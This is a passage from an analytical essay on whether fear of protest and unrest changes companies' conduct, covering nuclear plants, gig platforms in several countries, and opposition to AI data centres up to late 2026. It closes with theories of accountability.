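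Germany and Austria have been more consistent in rejecting nuclear power. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, and in October 2025 engineers blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once one of its largest nuclear plants. Austria put its ban into the constitution in 1999.

Most of these policies lasted for decades after the protests died down in the 1980s, which suggests that fear of disorder wasn't what sustained them. They came under pressure when Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove up gas prices and governments wanted low-carbon electricity, so the reversals look like ordinary changes in energy policy.

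The victories at individual sites have lasted better than the national bans. Nobody has opened a reactor at Wyhl, Kaiseraugst, Zwentendorf or Lemóniz. A parliament can repeal a ban with one vote, but a company that wanted to build at Wyhl today would need a new design, new permits and new loans, and could expect new lawsuits.

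## Ride-hailing and delivery platforms: what protests changed

Unlike a reactor under construction, Uber, the American ride-hailing company, has little for protesters to occupy. Its drivers use their own cars, and it can change their pay by updating its software. Food-delivery companies work in much the same way. If fear of unrest can change how firms like these behave, it can probably change how many others do.

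Platforms also usually treat drivers and couriers as independent contractors, which in many countries leaves them without a minimum wage, sick pay or a recognised union. These workers have the same trouble striking as the scattered weavers Hobsbawm described, because nobody can watch every restaurant to see who is still working.

The software makes a strike even harder to win. Suppose a delivery app handles 10,000 orders in a city every evening. If some couriers strike, the company can offer the others an extra 20 rupees per order that evening, at a cost of at most 200,000 rupees. Making the increase permanent for everyone would cost 73 million rupees a year, so the company would rather pay the bonus, even if the couriers strike quite often.

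Platforms are vulnerable because they need a licence, or at least tolerant officials, wherever they operate. Unlike Heathcoat, they can't move away from a hostile city without losing their customers there. They also sell speed, which a crowd can disrupt for a day or two. Governments are a greater threat because they can shut the service down.

### Paris, June 2015

UberPop let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars, often for less than a taxi would charge. Licensed taxi drivers wanted it shut down. France had banned the service six months before Uber withdrew it, according to The Local's *Uber suspends UberPop service in France* (2015). But Uber's managers had said they would keep operating it until a court ruled against them, and Fortune (2015) reported that the company paid drivers' fines.

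Events then moved quickly:

- On 25 June, taxi drivers blocked roads, ambushed Uber drivers and lit fires, according to Business Insider's *Uber is suspending one of its services in France*. The government ordered a nationwide crackdown on UberPop the same day.
- On 29 June, police detained two Uber executives, Thibaud Simphal and Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, who later learned that they would face trial in September.
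- On 3 July, Uber suspended UberPop.

Simphal, who ran Uber in France, told *Le Monde* that the company was acting "primarily to assure the safety of Uber drivers". He also said it wanted to open a dialogue with the authorities (Euronews, 2015). The danger was real, since taxi drivers had attacked and even burned Uber cars. But Simphal had been in custody that week, and saying that Uber was protecting its drivers made the company look much better than saying it had given in to the police.

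The riot and the arrests came only four days apart, so the timing can't show which mattered more. The ban alone had clearly not been enough, because Uber had ignored it for months.

Uber may also have been bargaining, giving up UberPop, which was illegal, in return for help with its legal, licensed service. The Uber Files, a leak of more than 124,000 company records published in 2022, showed that Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, formed an alliance with Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, during the unrest (Press Herald). The Guardian, which obtained the records, reported that Macron promised Kalanick a reform of the law at around the time of the suspension, and that France later made it easier to qualify as a driver for the licensed service. Uber had already said it would try to move its UberPop drivers to that service.

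France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban in September 2015, and a criminal court fined Uber 800,000 euros in June 2016. The taxi drivers had got rid of UberPop, which had not returned a year after the riot, but they were still competing with Uber for passengers in Paris.

Kalanick also saw a use for the violence. During another round of taxi strikes in 2016, he wanted Uber drivers in Paris to hold a counter-protest. When an executive warned him that far-right thugs were among the taxi protesters, Kalanick replied that it was worth it and that "Violence guarantee[s] success", according to Engadget's *Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick reportedly saw violence against drivers*. The journalists' consortium ICIJ concluded that Uber had tried to exploit attacks on its drivers to win support. Kalanick's spokesperson denied that he had ever suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers'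 safety.

Whatever Kalanick meant, the tactic is possible because a government can end a fight between taxi drivers and Uber by legalising Uber. A company whose contractors are the ones attacked may have less to fear from a riot than a mill owner who could lose his own machines.

### China, 2021

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into couriers who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by software. Couriers wanted more time, better pay and cover for injuries. The two largest delivery companies responded to public anger within days. Meituan promised its riders up to eight minutes of leeway, and Ele.me gave customers a button to say they would wait longer.

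Chinese couriers went on many small strikes in these years, but there was no riot comparable to the one in Paris. The state acted against courier organisers before it regulated the platforms. In February 2021, Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, who ran a mutual-aid network for thousands of riders, and he spent almost a year in custody. On 26 July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms to make sure riders earned at least the local minimum wage, to relax delivery deadlines and to help riders get social insurance. Meituan's shares fell by about 14 percent that day, so investors evidently expected the rules to cost it money.

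Meituan promised to comply and publicly explained how it calculated delivery times. In July 2022, a year after the rules came out, the government began an injury insurance scheme for platform workers in seven provinces and cities, though most riders were still not employees.

Chen's detention suggests that officials worried about riders organising. But in 2021 China also fined the online retailer Alibaba, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi and banned most for-profit school tutoring. The courier rules were part of this much wider campaign to control private companies, and the government might have issued them even if riders had been content. Without internal documents, it is hard to say how much fear of disorder contributed to the rules.

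Competition explains a later improvement better than the threat of unrest does. In February 2025 the retailer JD.com moved into food delivery and promised social insurance to its full-time riders. Meituan made a similar promise almost at once, although the threat of unrest among its own riders had not grown that week.

### Indonesia after August 2025

Indonesian motorcycle-taxi drivers had been campaigning for lower commissions well before the riots of 2025. In May that year, they turned off their apps and marched to demand that platforms take no more than 10 percent of each fare. The official limit was then 20 percent.

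The disorder that August began with protests in Jakarta against generous allowances for members of parliament. On 28 August, during the protests, a police armoured vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old delivery rider. Riots spread across the country, and at least ten people died, including three in a fire at a council building in Makassar. The crowds were angry with politicians and the police, and hardly at all with the apps.

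The government's first concessions addressed that anger. President Prabowo Subianto announced cuts to politicians' perks, but he also told the police and army to act firmly against rioters. Police detained thousands of people. The platforms offered condolences but left their commissions unchanged.

Prabowo did not make public a regulation on drivers' pay and protection until 1 May 2026. Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼《2026年第27号总统令》已正式发布 政府协调三大部门联合执法* (2026) describes it as answering drivers' long-standing demands. The regulation caps the commission at 8 percent, lower than drivers had asked for. On a fare of 20,000 rupiah, a driver who used to keep 16,000 would now keep 18,400, or 15 percent more. The gain will be smaller if platforms cut bonuses, or if they raise prices and lose passengers.

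Gojek, one of the largest platforms, welcomed the regulation, as Akhir (2026), in *Perpres Ojol Terbit, Ini Kata Gojek*, reported. Perhaps the firms were relieved about what it left out. Labour unions wanted drivers to become employees, whereas the platforms backed a government plan to class them as owners of tiny businesses, according to Khalisha (2026), in *Are Grab, Gojek drivers entrepreneurs?*

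Fear of more riots like those of August 2025 might have encouraged Prabowo, and a delivery rider's death had certainly made drivers harder to ignore. But he announced the limit eight months after the riots, on Labour Day, and drivers had been asking for something like it all along. The government also moved slowly afterwards, which it probably would not have done if it had expected riots over commissions. In August 2026 it promised to issue the regulation before the 17th (Antara News (2026), *Govt to issue presidential rule on "ojol" before August 17*), but it did not officially launch it until 8 October. The ministries then had until the end of December to write the detailed rules. They were still drafting them on 23 October, when the minister responsible said he did not want to rush (Yudha (2026), *Aturan Turunan Perpres Ojol Masih Digodok, Ini Penjelasan Menteri Maman*).

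### India's ten-minute promise

Indian grocery apps such as Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart built their brands on ten-minute delivery. Riders said the deadline pushed them to take risks on the road. Their unions called strikes for 25 and 31 December 2025, two of the busiest days of the year, and demanded better pay, social security and an end to ten-minute delivery.

The strikes did little visible damage. A union federation claimed that more than 200,000 workers took part, according to Storyboard18's *Zomato, Blinkit parent Eternal reports record New Year’s Eve orders*. But Deepinder Goyal, who ran Eternal, the parent company of Blinkit and the restaurant app Zomato, announced that more than 450,000 riders had delivered a record 7.5 million orders across the two apps on the 31st. He credited local police with keeping "the small number of miscreants in check", as quoted in Inc42's *Delivery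 Platforms Log Record Festive Orders Despite Gig Workers’ Strike*. Goyal had an interest in playing down the strike, but The Hitavada's *E-com, food delivery services largely unaffected by gig workers’ strike* (2026) also found that services ran almost normally. It noted that firms had offered riders extra pay, as they usually do on holidays.

Lost sales therefore can't explain why the government intervened and the companies changed their advertising. On 10 January 2026 the labour ministry met the companies in private and asked them to stop promoting a ten-minute service, according to two sources cited in Khaleej Times' *India orders quick commerce platforms to stop '10-minute' delivery services* (2026). Within days Blinkit replaced "10,000+ products delivered in 10 minutes" with "30,000+ products delivered at your doorstep". Other apps made similar changes.

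This was a clear case of a firm changing only its message. On 13 January Eternal itself told the stock exchange that there was "no change in business model" at Blinkit that could materially affect the company (Eternal's *Clarification on news item* (2026)). Several riders told Srivastav (2026), in *10-Minute Delivery Gone, Work Stays the Same*, that their deadlines and incentives had not changed, and the Blinkit app was still showing delivery times of under ten minutes. The ministry had issued no written order.

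The strikes probably helped get the minister's attention. Hindustan Times' *Why govt asked Blinkit, Zepto, other quick-commerce platforms to step back* (2026) attributed the intervention to "months of growing unrest" among riders, but this unrest was mostly strikes and complaints, which are lawful pressure. A member of parliament, Raghav Chadha, had raised the issue in the upper house, and one union had sent the minister a list of demands on 24 December. The same union complained to the National Human Rights Commission on 12 January, too late to have prompted the meeting.

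Riders also got new rules on social security, but the strikes did little to bring them about. The underlying law came into force on 21 November 2025, before the first strike, as the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Welfare of Gig Workers* (2026) confirms. The draft rules are dated 30 December, five days after the first strike and one day before the bigger one, and officials can hardly have written them in that time. The final version followed in May 2026.

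Competition was meanwhile pushing companies to deliver faster. In June 2026 Amazon (2026) was advertising clothes and electronics "delivered in minutes", and it soon announced plans to expand its rapid service to more than 300 Indian cities and towns. Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon’s Rapid Delivery Push Triggers $15 Billion Rout for Eternal, Swiggy* (2026) attributes a $15 billion fall in the two companies' value to the news. Regardless of its slogan, a firm facing such a rival has a strong reason to keep its riders moving quickly.

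By August 2026, a union leader in the southern state of Telangana had again called for an end to the ten-minute option and a return to the old pay rates.

### Brazil and California, where the companies held out

Brazilian couriers stopped work on 1 July 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, and again on 25 July. They wanted higher rates, insurance, protective equipment and an end to arbitrary suspensions from the apps. The marches were large and mostly peaceful, and many customers supported the couriers by not ordering.

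The platforms did not accept the main pay demands, and a year later couriers still had no new law. In January 2022, Brazil's Congress required accident insurance and some sick pay, but only during the pandemic emergency, which the government ended that spring. The news agency Agência Pública reported in 2022 that marketing firms working for iFood, the largest Brazilian delivery app, had posed as couriers on social media pages and tried to weaken the movement.

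In California, workers lost even though state law initially favored them. A law that took effect in January 2020 made it much harder to classify drivers as contractors, and that August a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat them as employees. The companies threatened to stop operating in the state, and an appeals court let them keep treating drivers as contractors while it considered the case.

Uber, Lyft, the delivery company DoorDash and others also took the question to the voters. They spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from the law in return for a limited earnings guarantee and help with health insurance. It passed in November 2020 with about 59 percent of the vote. A judge struck it down in August 2021, but it stayed in force during the appeals, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

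Disorder played almost no part in the fight over Proposition 22, so the result counts mainly against the view that lawful pressure restrains companies. Companies can also use courts, threats to withdraw and campaign spending, and they usually have more money. Still, the drivers' unions survived the defeat, and in October 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors.

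### Burned robotaxis in Los Angeles

A robotaxi company owns its cars, so crowds can damage its property more easily than Uber's. On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles set fire to five driverless cars belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Nobody had made any demands of Waymo, and the company said it did not think anyone had singled out its cars.

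President Trump had already sent in the National Guard, and the mayor imposed a downtown curfew two days later. Waymo removed its cars from the area and suspended service there, then reduced service again around large demonstrations the following weekend.

Waymo responded quickly to the crowd, and its managers plainly feared losing more cars, but the response lasted only days. Before the end of June the company had expanded its service area in Los Angeles, and that November it began taking passengers on the city's freeways. Waymo could send its cars across town until the streets were calm, which was cheaper than hiring guards or making a concession.

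### Crowds, or governments that worry about crowds

Waymo is the only one of these companies that clearly gave way to a crowd, and it only stopped operating downtown for a few days. Uber may also have given way to protesters in Paris, but the evidence suggests that the police were at least as likely to be the cause. In China, Indonesia and India, the companies made their main changes after officials told them to. Angry workers usually seem to influence platforms through the state, because platforms need its permission to operate.

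It is harder to tell whether those officials acted out of fear. Telangana is a small example of a threat working before anyone carried it out. In August 2026, unions there called an indefinite strike, and the state government summoned Uber, Swiggy, Zomato and others to an emergency meeting. The labour minister promised to speed up rules for platform workers and a welfare board. The unions then postponed the strike for ten days, according to *Telangana Gig Workers Postpone Strike for 10 Days After Govt Assurance* (2026). But the minister wanted to prevent a strike rather than a riot, and he had offered only promises.

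An authoritarian government that fears disorder can probably force a platform to change more quickly than a democracy can, though China is the only authoritarian state among these cases. Its government issued broad rules without having to win over voters or wait for a court, and the companies did not openly resist. In France, Uber defied a ban while it waited for judges to rule, and in California the companies got voters to overrule the legislature.

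The Chinese government can also choose how strictly to enforce the new rules. Chinese riders have no legal right to strike and no independent union, and Chen's arrest gave them good reason not to organise one, so they had to rely on officials to hold the companies to the rules. Police in democracies act against strikers too, as Goyal's thanks to the police suggest, but the Telangana unions could set the government a ten-day deadline and publicly threaten to protest again.

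## How AI developers have responded to public anger

Unlike Uber, AI developers have large buildings that opponents can find. A chatbot runs on thousands of chips in a data centre, which can't be moved to avoid protesters and needs land, a big grid connection and usually the approval of local officials. Much of the organised opposition to AI in the United States in 2025 and 2026 therefore targeted data centres, and it looked more like the nuclear siting fights than the disputes over delivery apps.

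### The lawful opposition

Data Center Watch (2026), a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counted 833 groups opposing data centres in 49 states in the first quarter of 2026. That was more than double the 396 that Fortune (2026) gives for the end of 2025. Growth then almost stopped, perhaps because most places with a proposed data centre already had a group. The count for April to June was 843, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

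Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed the usual complaints as electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and lost green space. Many people also fear that AI will take their jobs. But much of the anger at data centers would be just as strong toward a smelter, and a company can satisfy residents worried about their electricity bills without changing its AI.

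The complaint about bills is mostly about who pays for the grid. Suppose a data centre needs a $200 million upgrade and its own charges cover only half. If the utility has 400,000 other customers, they would pay the remaining $100 million, which is $250 each, or $12.50 a year over 20 years before interest. That is a small addition to a bill, but ten such data centres would add $125 a year.

Opponents have mainly used petitions, public hearings and state legislatures. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposed statewide moratoriums (temporary bans) in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a moratorium. In the second quarter, a petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

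### How much the opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch says local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter, though these still made up more than half of the large developments the group began tracking in those months.

These totals probably overstate the opposition's strength because they combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. In the first report, which covered about two years, blocked projects were worth $18 billion and delayed ones $46 billion, so blocked projects made up only 28 percent of the total value. If the second quarter of 2026 had the same mix, opponents blocked about $19 billion in projects and delayed the other $49 billion.

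The cause of a project's delay is also hard to identify. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the research firm Sightline Climate's estimate that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could face delays, and it lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside local opposition. A project that faces local opposition but also lacks a transformer would be late even without the opposition.

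SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, has criticised the claim that half of the year's data centres are delayed. It blames forecasts that take developers' announcements at face value. The same problem could affect any total in dollars, including Data Center Watch's, though SemiAnalysis did not name that group. If a developer announces a $10 billion campus without the money to build it, and the town rejects it, opponents appear to have stopped $10 billion of construction. Data Center Watch also sells its full reports to readers who worry about political risk, so it has little reason to understate that risk.

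On the other hand, the totals miss projects that nobody proposed. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments adopting moratoriums before any developer has applied. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal when its council adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs to 2031. If a developer then rules out Harpersville as a site, there is no blocked project to count, just as historians have no record of the machines that mill owners never ordered.

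The industry as a whole has kept growing. Construction Dive, a trade publication, found that the number of planned and operating data centres nearly tripled between March and August 2026. Opposition may have caused some of that growth. A company that needs five sites and expects half of all towns to refuse will apply to ten. This doubles the number of planned projects, and opponents can block five of them without reducing what the company builds. Wal-Mart seems to have treated some of its store proposals in much the same way.

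### Attacks and threats

A very small number of people have turned to crime. Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The fire burned an outside gate. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports that, according to authorities, he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

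The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. His lawyer accuses prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case into an attempted murder" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The defendant's lawyer said his client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

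If that is right, the attack is poor evidence of how angry the public is. It may still have frightened executives, who can't know whether others might do the same.

In September 2026 about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Vandals also damaged a nearby building used by an AI company. According to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. The title's "ransack" seems too strong for what the police described. Mila was an odd target because its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI.

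Wilkins adds that scores of people in the United States have been arrested after protesting or defying officials at local meetings about data centres. Refusing to leave a council meeting may be an offence, but it is far less serious than firebombing a house, so a total that combined the two would be a poor measure of physical danger.

The clearest example of a latent threat came in late 2025. Stop AI, an activist group that wants a ban on AI as capable as people, warned OpenAI and the police that a co-founder the group had expelled might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, and no attack came. The lockdown was a sensible form of hardening, but it did not change what OpenAI was building.

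### What the companies offered

| When | What the company did | Stated reason | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT | Protecting teenagers | OpenAI can change them |
| October 2025 | Microsoft dropped a data centre planned for Caledonia, Wisconsin | Feedback from residents | Final for that site, but Microsoft kept looking nearby |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI locked down its offices | A warning of violence | Temporary |
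| January 2026 | Microsoft promised to pay enough for power to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, to replace more water than it uses and not to ask for local property tax cuts | Neighbours should not bear the cost of its growth | A public promise, which a town can enforce only if a contract or regulator includes it |
| August 2026 | Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments | Benefiting communities | Voluntary |
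| Summer 2026 | OpenAI courted state and local officials | Answering concerns about electricity and water | Not binding |

Microsoft's promises come closest to showing that public anger can discipline a company, because they address the electricity and water use that neighbours complain about. But the promises still depend on someone working out a fair share of the grid's costs, and the utility, the company and the residents may disagree on what that is.

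Meta's fund is more like the charitable giving of the boycotted firms that McDonnell and King studied. It may do a lot of good, but raising teachers' pay does not reduce the noise from a data centre. The fund is also fairly cheap. It costs less than the average disputed project, which is about $1.7 billion based on Data Center Watch's first-quarter figures.

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that the company's approach is to listen and respond "with specifics to the concerns of locals". He called this democracy in action. It is lawful, and a company that listens may well improve its plans. But a company can also use lobbying to get the same plan approved with better publicity.

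Companies and their backers have also spent money on elections, sometimes on opposing sides. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, funded other candidates. *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (Lansing, 2026) calls their results mixed, but the winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote a California law that makes leading developers publish safety plans.

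It is hard to find a model that a company trained differently, or held back, because of the protests. The parental controls were a real change to a product, but they followed a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide, and the lawsuit worked without anyone having to fear a riot.

### Why a company might pay without being afraid

A company can have good financial reasons to make concessions even if nobody has threatened it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a town will refuse its data centre, and that a refusal would cost it $300 million in wasted work and a later opening elsewhere. Its expected loss is

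0.40 × 300 = $120 million

Promising to pay for the entire grid upgrade would cost the developer $60 million and cut the chance of refusal to 15 percent. This would reduce the expected loss by $75 million, to $45 million. The developer should make the promise because it saves more than it costs.

If the chance of refusal had been only 20 percent and the promise had halved it, the saving would have been $30 million, too little for the developer to make the promise. This may be why companies were slow to make such promises when most towns still welcomed data centres.

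Companies may also have reasons to pay for power that are unrelated to the neighbours. Where the grid is short of capacity, a company that pays for its own supply could get connected sooner. If so, some of what looks like a concession is money the company would have spent anyway to open on time.

### When executives talk about sharing the gains

Some AI executives have gone well beyond electricity bills and called for governments to share out AI's profits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects AI to concentrate wealth to an extreme degree and thinks this morally justifies heavier taxes. His practical argument to billionaires is that if they don't support a good version of such a tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

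Amodei presumably means angry voters and the politicians who answer to them, since a mob in the street cannot design a tax. His worry therefore seems to be about Congress rather than unrest. That danger is real, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public take a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies, according to *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the industry.

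The line also seems aimed at readers who reject the moral argument, so it is better evidence of what Amodei thinks would persuade other rich people than of what he himself fears. Earl Grey's warning to the House of Lords about revolution is hard to interpret for the same reason.

These ideas appeared early, which is some evidence of conviction. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed taxing large companies and privately held land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and distributing the proceeds to every adult citizen. The companies would pay in shares. ChatGPT did not exist yet and data centres were not an election issue, so he can't have been responding to the current backlash, though he may have expected one.

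Supporting a tax that Congress has not passed is also weak evidence of conviction, because it costs a company nothing this year and makes it look generous. Backing a particular bill with a specified rate, over the objections of the company's own investors, would be much more convincing. Private letters or board papers that made the same argument would also help.

What executives say about AI may make people angrier. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that presenting AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. People who hear that their jobs are going and that nobody can do anything about it may give up on petitions. This is awkward for executives who sincerely expect mass unemployment, since they should probably warn people about it, but they could at least avoid suggesting that voters have no say.

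### From town votes to the midterms

Local votes showed politicians how unpopular data centres had become. On 2 June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban by 86 percent to 14.

In 2025 Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, boasted about Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on AI infrastructure in the state. He changed his position in 2026. On 18 August he signed an executive order that set new requirements for developers on energy costs, transparency and the environment, and gave municipalities more say. He also criticised "predatory developers" for trying to bully local officials. VandeHei and Allen point out that his Republican opponent in November was campaigning to halt data-centre development altogether.

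Shapiro probably wanted to keep his opponent from using the issue against him. Residents may also have persuaded him, though elected officials tend to be more receptive to complaints a few months before an election. The order let developers keep building if they met its conditions.

The best private evidence is a memo that the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm sent to major AI companies about Senator Jon Husted's re-election race in Ohio. The committee warned that if he lost and data centres got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash*). It told the companies they had to fix how Ohioans saw them.

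The quoted passages are all about votes, with no mention of violence. In them, the campaign committee also asks for a better image, which a company could try to achieve without changing any of its data centres. The memo should be read with some caution, though, because a committee that wants rich companies to help in a close race has a strong incentive to exaggerate what they stand to lose, much as a mill owner asking for soldiers had an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

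Republicans were also turning against data centres. In Wisconsin, their candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, ran advertisements attacking his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become a global AI hub. In Texas that summer, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections and ordered an audit of data-centre projects. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, wanted a full moratorium.

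On 3 November, voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans on data centres, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). Counts of the measures differ. *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026) counted 41 in eight states, while Data Center Watch had mentioned only 17 in September. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at 13 and says data centres lost in almost every place that voted on them. That is a bad result for the industry, even though Ruddock's article appeared on an advocacy group's site and places that hold such votes are likely to be places where opponents were already well organised.

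The candidates' results are harder to interpret. Hinojosa beat Abbott, and the new governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause in construction. Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996. But Ruddock acknowledges that voters were also thinking about the cost of living, corruption and immigration enforcement. In its September briefing, Data Center Watch found "limited evidence" that positions on data centres consistently decide elections.

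Abbott paused grid connections and still lost, so a concession does not guarantee a politician's safety. Perhaps he would have lost by more without the pause, or perhaps hardly anyone based their vote on it.

### Votes, costs or fear of violence

Votes and the risk of losing permits explain most of the concessions better than fear of violence does. Microsoft gave up its Caledonia site six months before the attack on Altman's home and made its promises on electricity and water three months before it, so the attack cannot have prompted either. Meta's fund came four months after the attack, but also in the middle of an election campaign in which both parties were criticising data centres, so timing alone can't show what prompted it.

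The companies made concessions to towns where officials and voters could refuse a building, while the violence and threats were directed elsewhere. The attack on Altman's home and the threats that followed targeted an executive and a headquarters, and the vandals in Montreal damaged research offices. Meta's funding for teachers and fire departments would have done little to protect its staff from violent strangers, so that was probably not its main purpose. Fear of violence led instead to a lockdown and, after the attack on Altman's home, a court order that bars the accused man from contacting him or other AI executives.

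The private evidence supports the same conclusion. Republicans and AI chief executives told VandeHei and Allen that they could not find a message to change public opinion fast enough, and the Ohio memo was about losing a Senate seat. This is good evidence that votes mattered, but weaker evidence that violence did not, because a company would be unlikely to discuss threats to its staff in an election memo and has good reasons to keep its security plans secret.

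Cost is harder to rule out as an explanation. A developer that can't get enough power may pay for its own supply whether or not anyone protests. Researchers could test this by comparing Microsoft's terms in towns that strongly opposed it and towns that welcomed it, on grids that are equally short of power. If the terms are the same, Microsoft probably didn't set them in response to local anger, though it might also offer every town the same terms to avoid new fights.

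It is too early to know whether the concessions will last. Harpersville's moratorium expires in February 2027. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026, and the 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, expires at the end of 2027. By then the midterms will be over, and some of the opposition groups may have broken up. If developers go back to asking for cheap power and tax breaks in those places, they were probably giving way to pressure in 2026, but if they keep paying, it may only be because contracts require it.

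## Whether fear of unrest can hold AI developers to account

Microsoft's promises of January 2026 covered the electricity and water its data centres use, not how it trains or tests AI. People who hope that public anger will restrain AI developers often also want the companies to answer for the risks of their models. Fear can change what a company does without making it answer to anyone. This difference matters more for AI than it did for threshing machines, because AI development is harder for outsiders to see than a machine on a neighbour's farm.

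### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose a developer releases a model before finishing its safety tests. A regulator could demand an explanation, decide whether it was good enough, and fine the company if it was not. Now suppose there is no regulator, and the company fears only that a crowd will attack its offices. The crowd has not asked about the tests and may never have heard of them. A good explanation would not protect the offices, and neither would finishing the tests if the crowd is angry about something else.

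Fear of unrest meets one part of Bovens's definition of accountability, the possibility of consequences. Bovens argues that a possible penalty, even one never imposed, is enough to distinguish being held to account from merely providing information. He also expects people to change their plans when they foresee a bad judgement, and a latent threat of unrest works the same way. But unrest meets little else in his definition, because it creates no duty to explain and there is no body that a company could satisfy or correct.

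Crowds also struggle with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Decisions in a large organisation pass through many people, and outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. Holding any member responsible for the whole organisation would avoid this problem, but Bovens thinks it is hard to reconcile with ordinary moral ideas, since a junior statistician is not as guilty as the director who ordered a fraud. Violent groups often do it anyway, as when ETA murdered engineers at Lemóniz over a decision that belonged to their employer and two governments.

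Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, do not count any use of force as accountability. In their view, people can hold someone accountable only if there is general agreement on the standards and on who has the right to apply them. They point out that states often describe a unilateral use of force as holding someone accountable when it is coercion. By the same reasoning, a company that fears a riot is constrained but not held to account.

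They do accept several informal kinds of accountability, three of which could apply to an AI developer:

- Market accountability, when investors or customers take their money elsewhere.
- Peer accountability, when other organisations judge a company's work and may refuse to cooperate with it.
- Public reputational accountability, when a company loses standing with the public at large.

The Brent Spar dispute shows why the difference between a public campaign and force matters. Greenpeace claimed that Shell's platform held 5,000 tons of oil, but later had to admit that this was a great overestimate. An independent marine body broadly confirmed Shell's own figures. Greenpeace depends on donors and on its reputation, so being wrong in public hurt it. A crowd that burns down a building because of a false rumour may have dispersed before anyone can correct it.

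This distinction is not perfectly sharp. In a later memo, Keohane (2006) conceded that informal kinds of accountability lack features that the formal kinds share, including a specified body with a right to impose penalties. No one appoints drivers who boycott a petrol station, for example. But unlike people who threaten to break the company's windows, they are withholding their own money, which everyone agrees they may do, and the company can win them back by explaining itself.

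### What angry people can see

Residents can see a new power line, a higher electricity bill or a neighbour who has lost her job, but not whether a developer skipped a safety test. Fortune (2025) linked signs of an AI backlash in that November's elections to data centres' demand for electricity and to worries about jobs and the cost of living. Grant and Keohane warn that in world politics, too, the public may not hear about the worst abuses.

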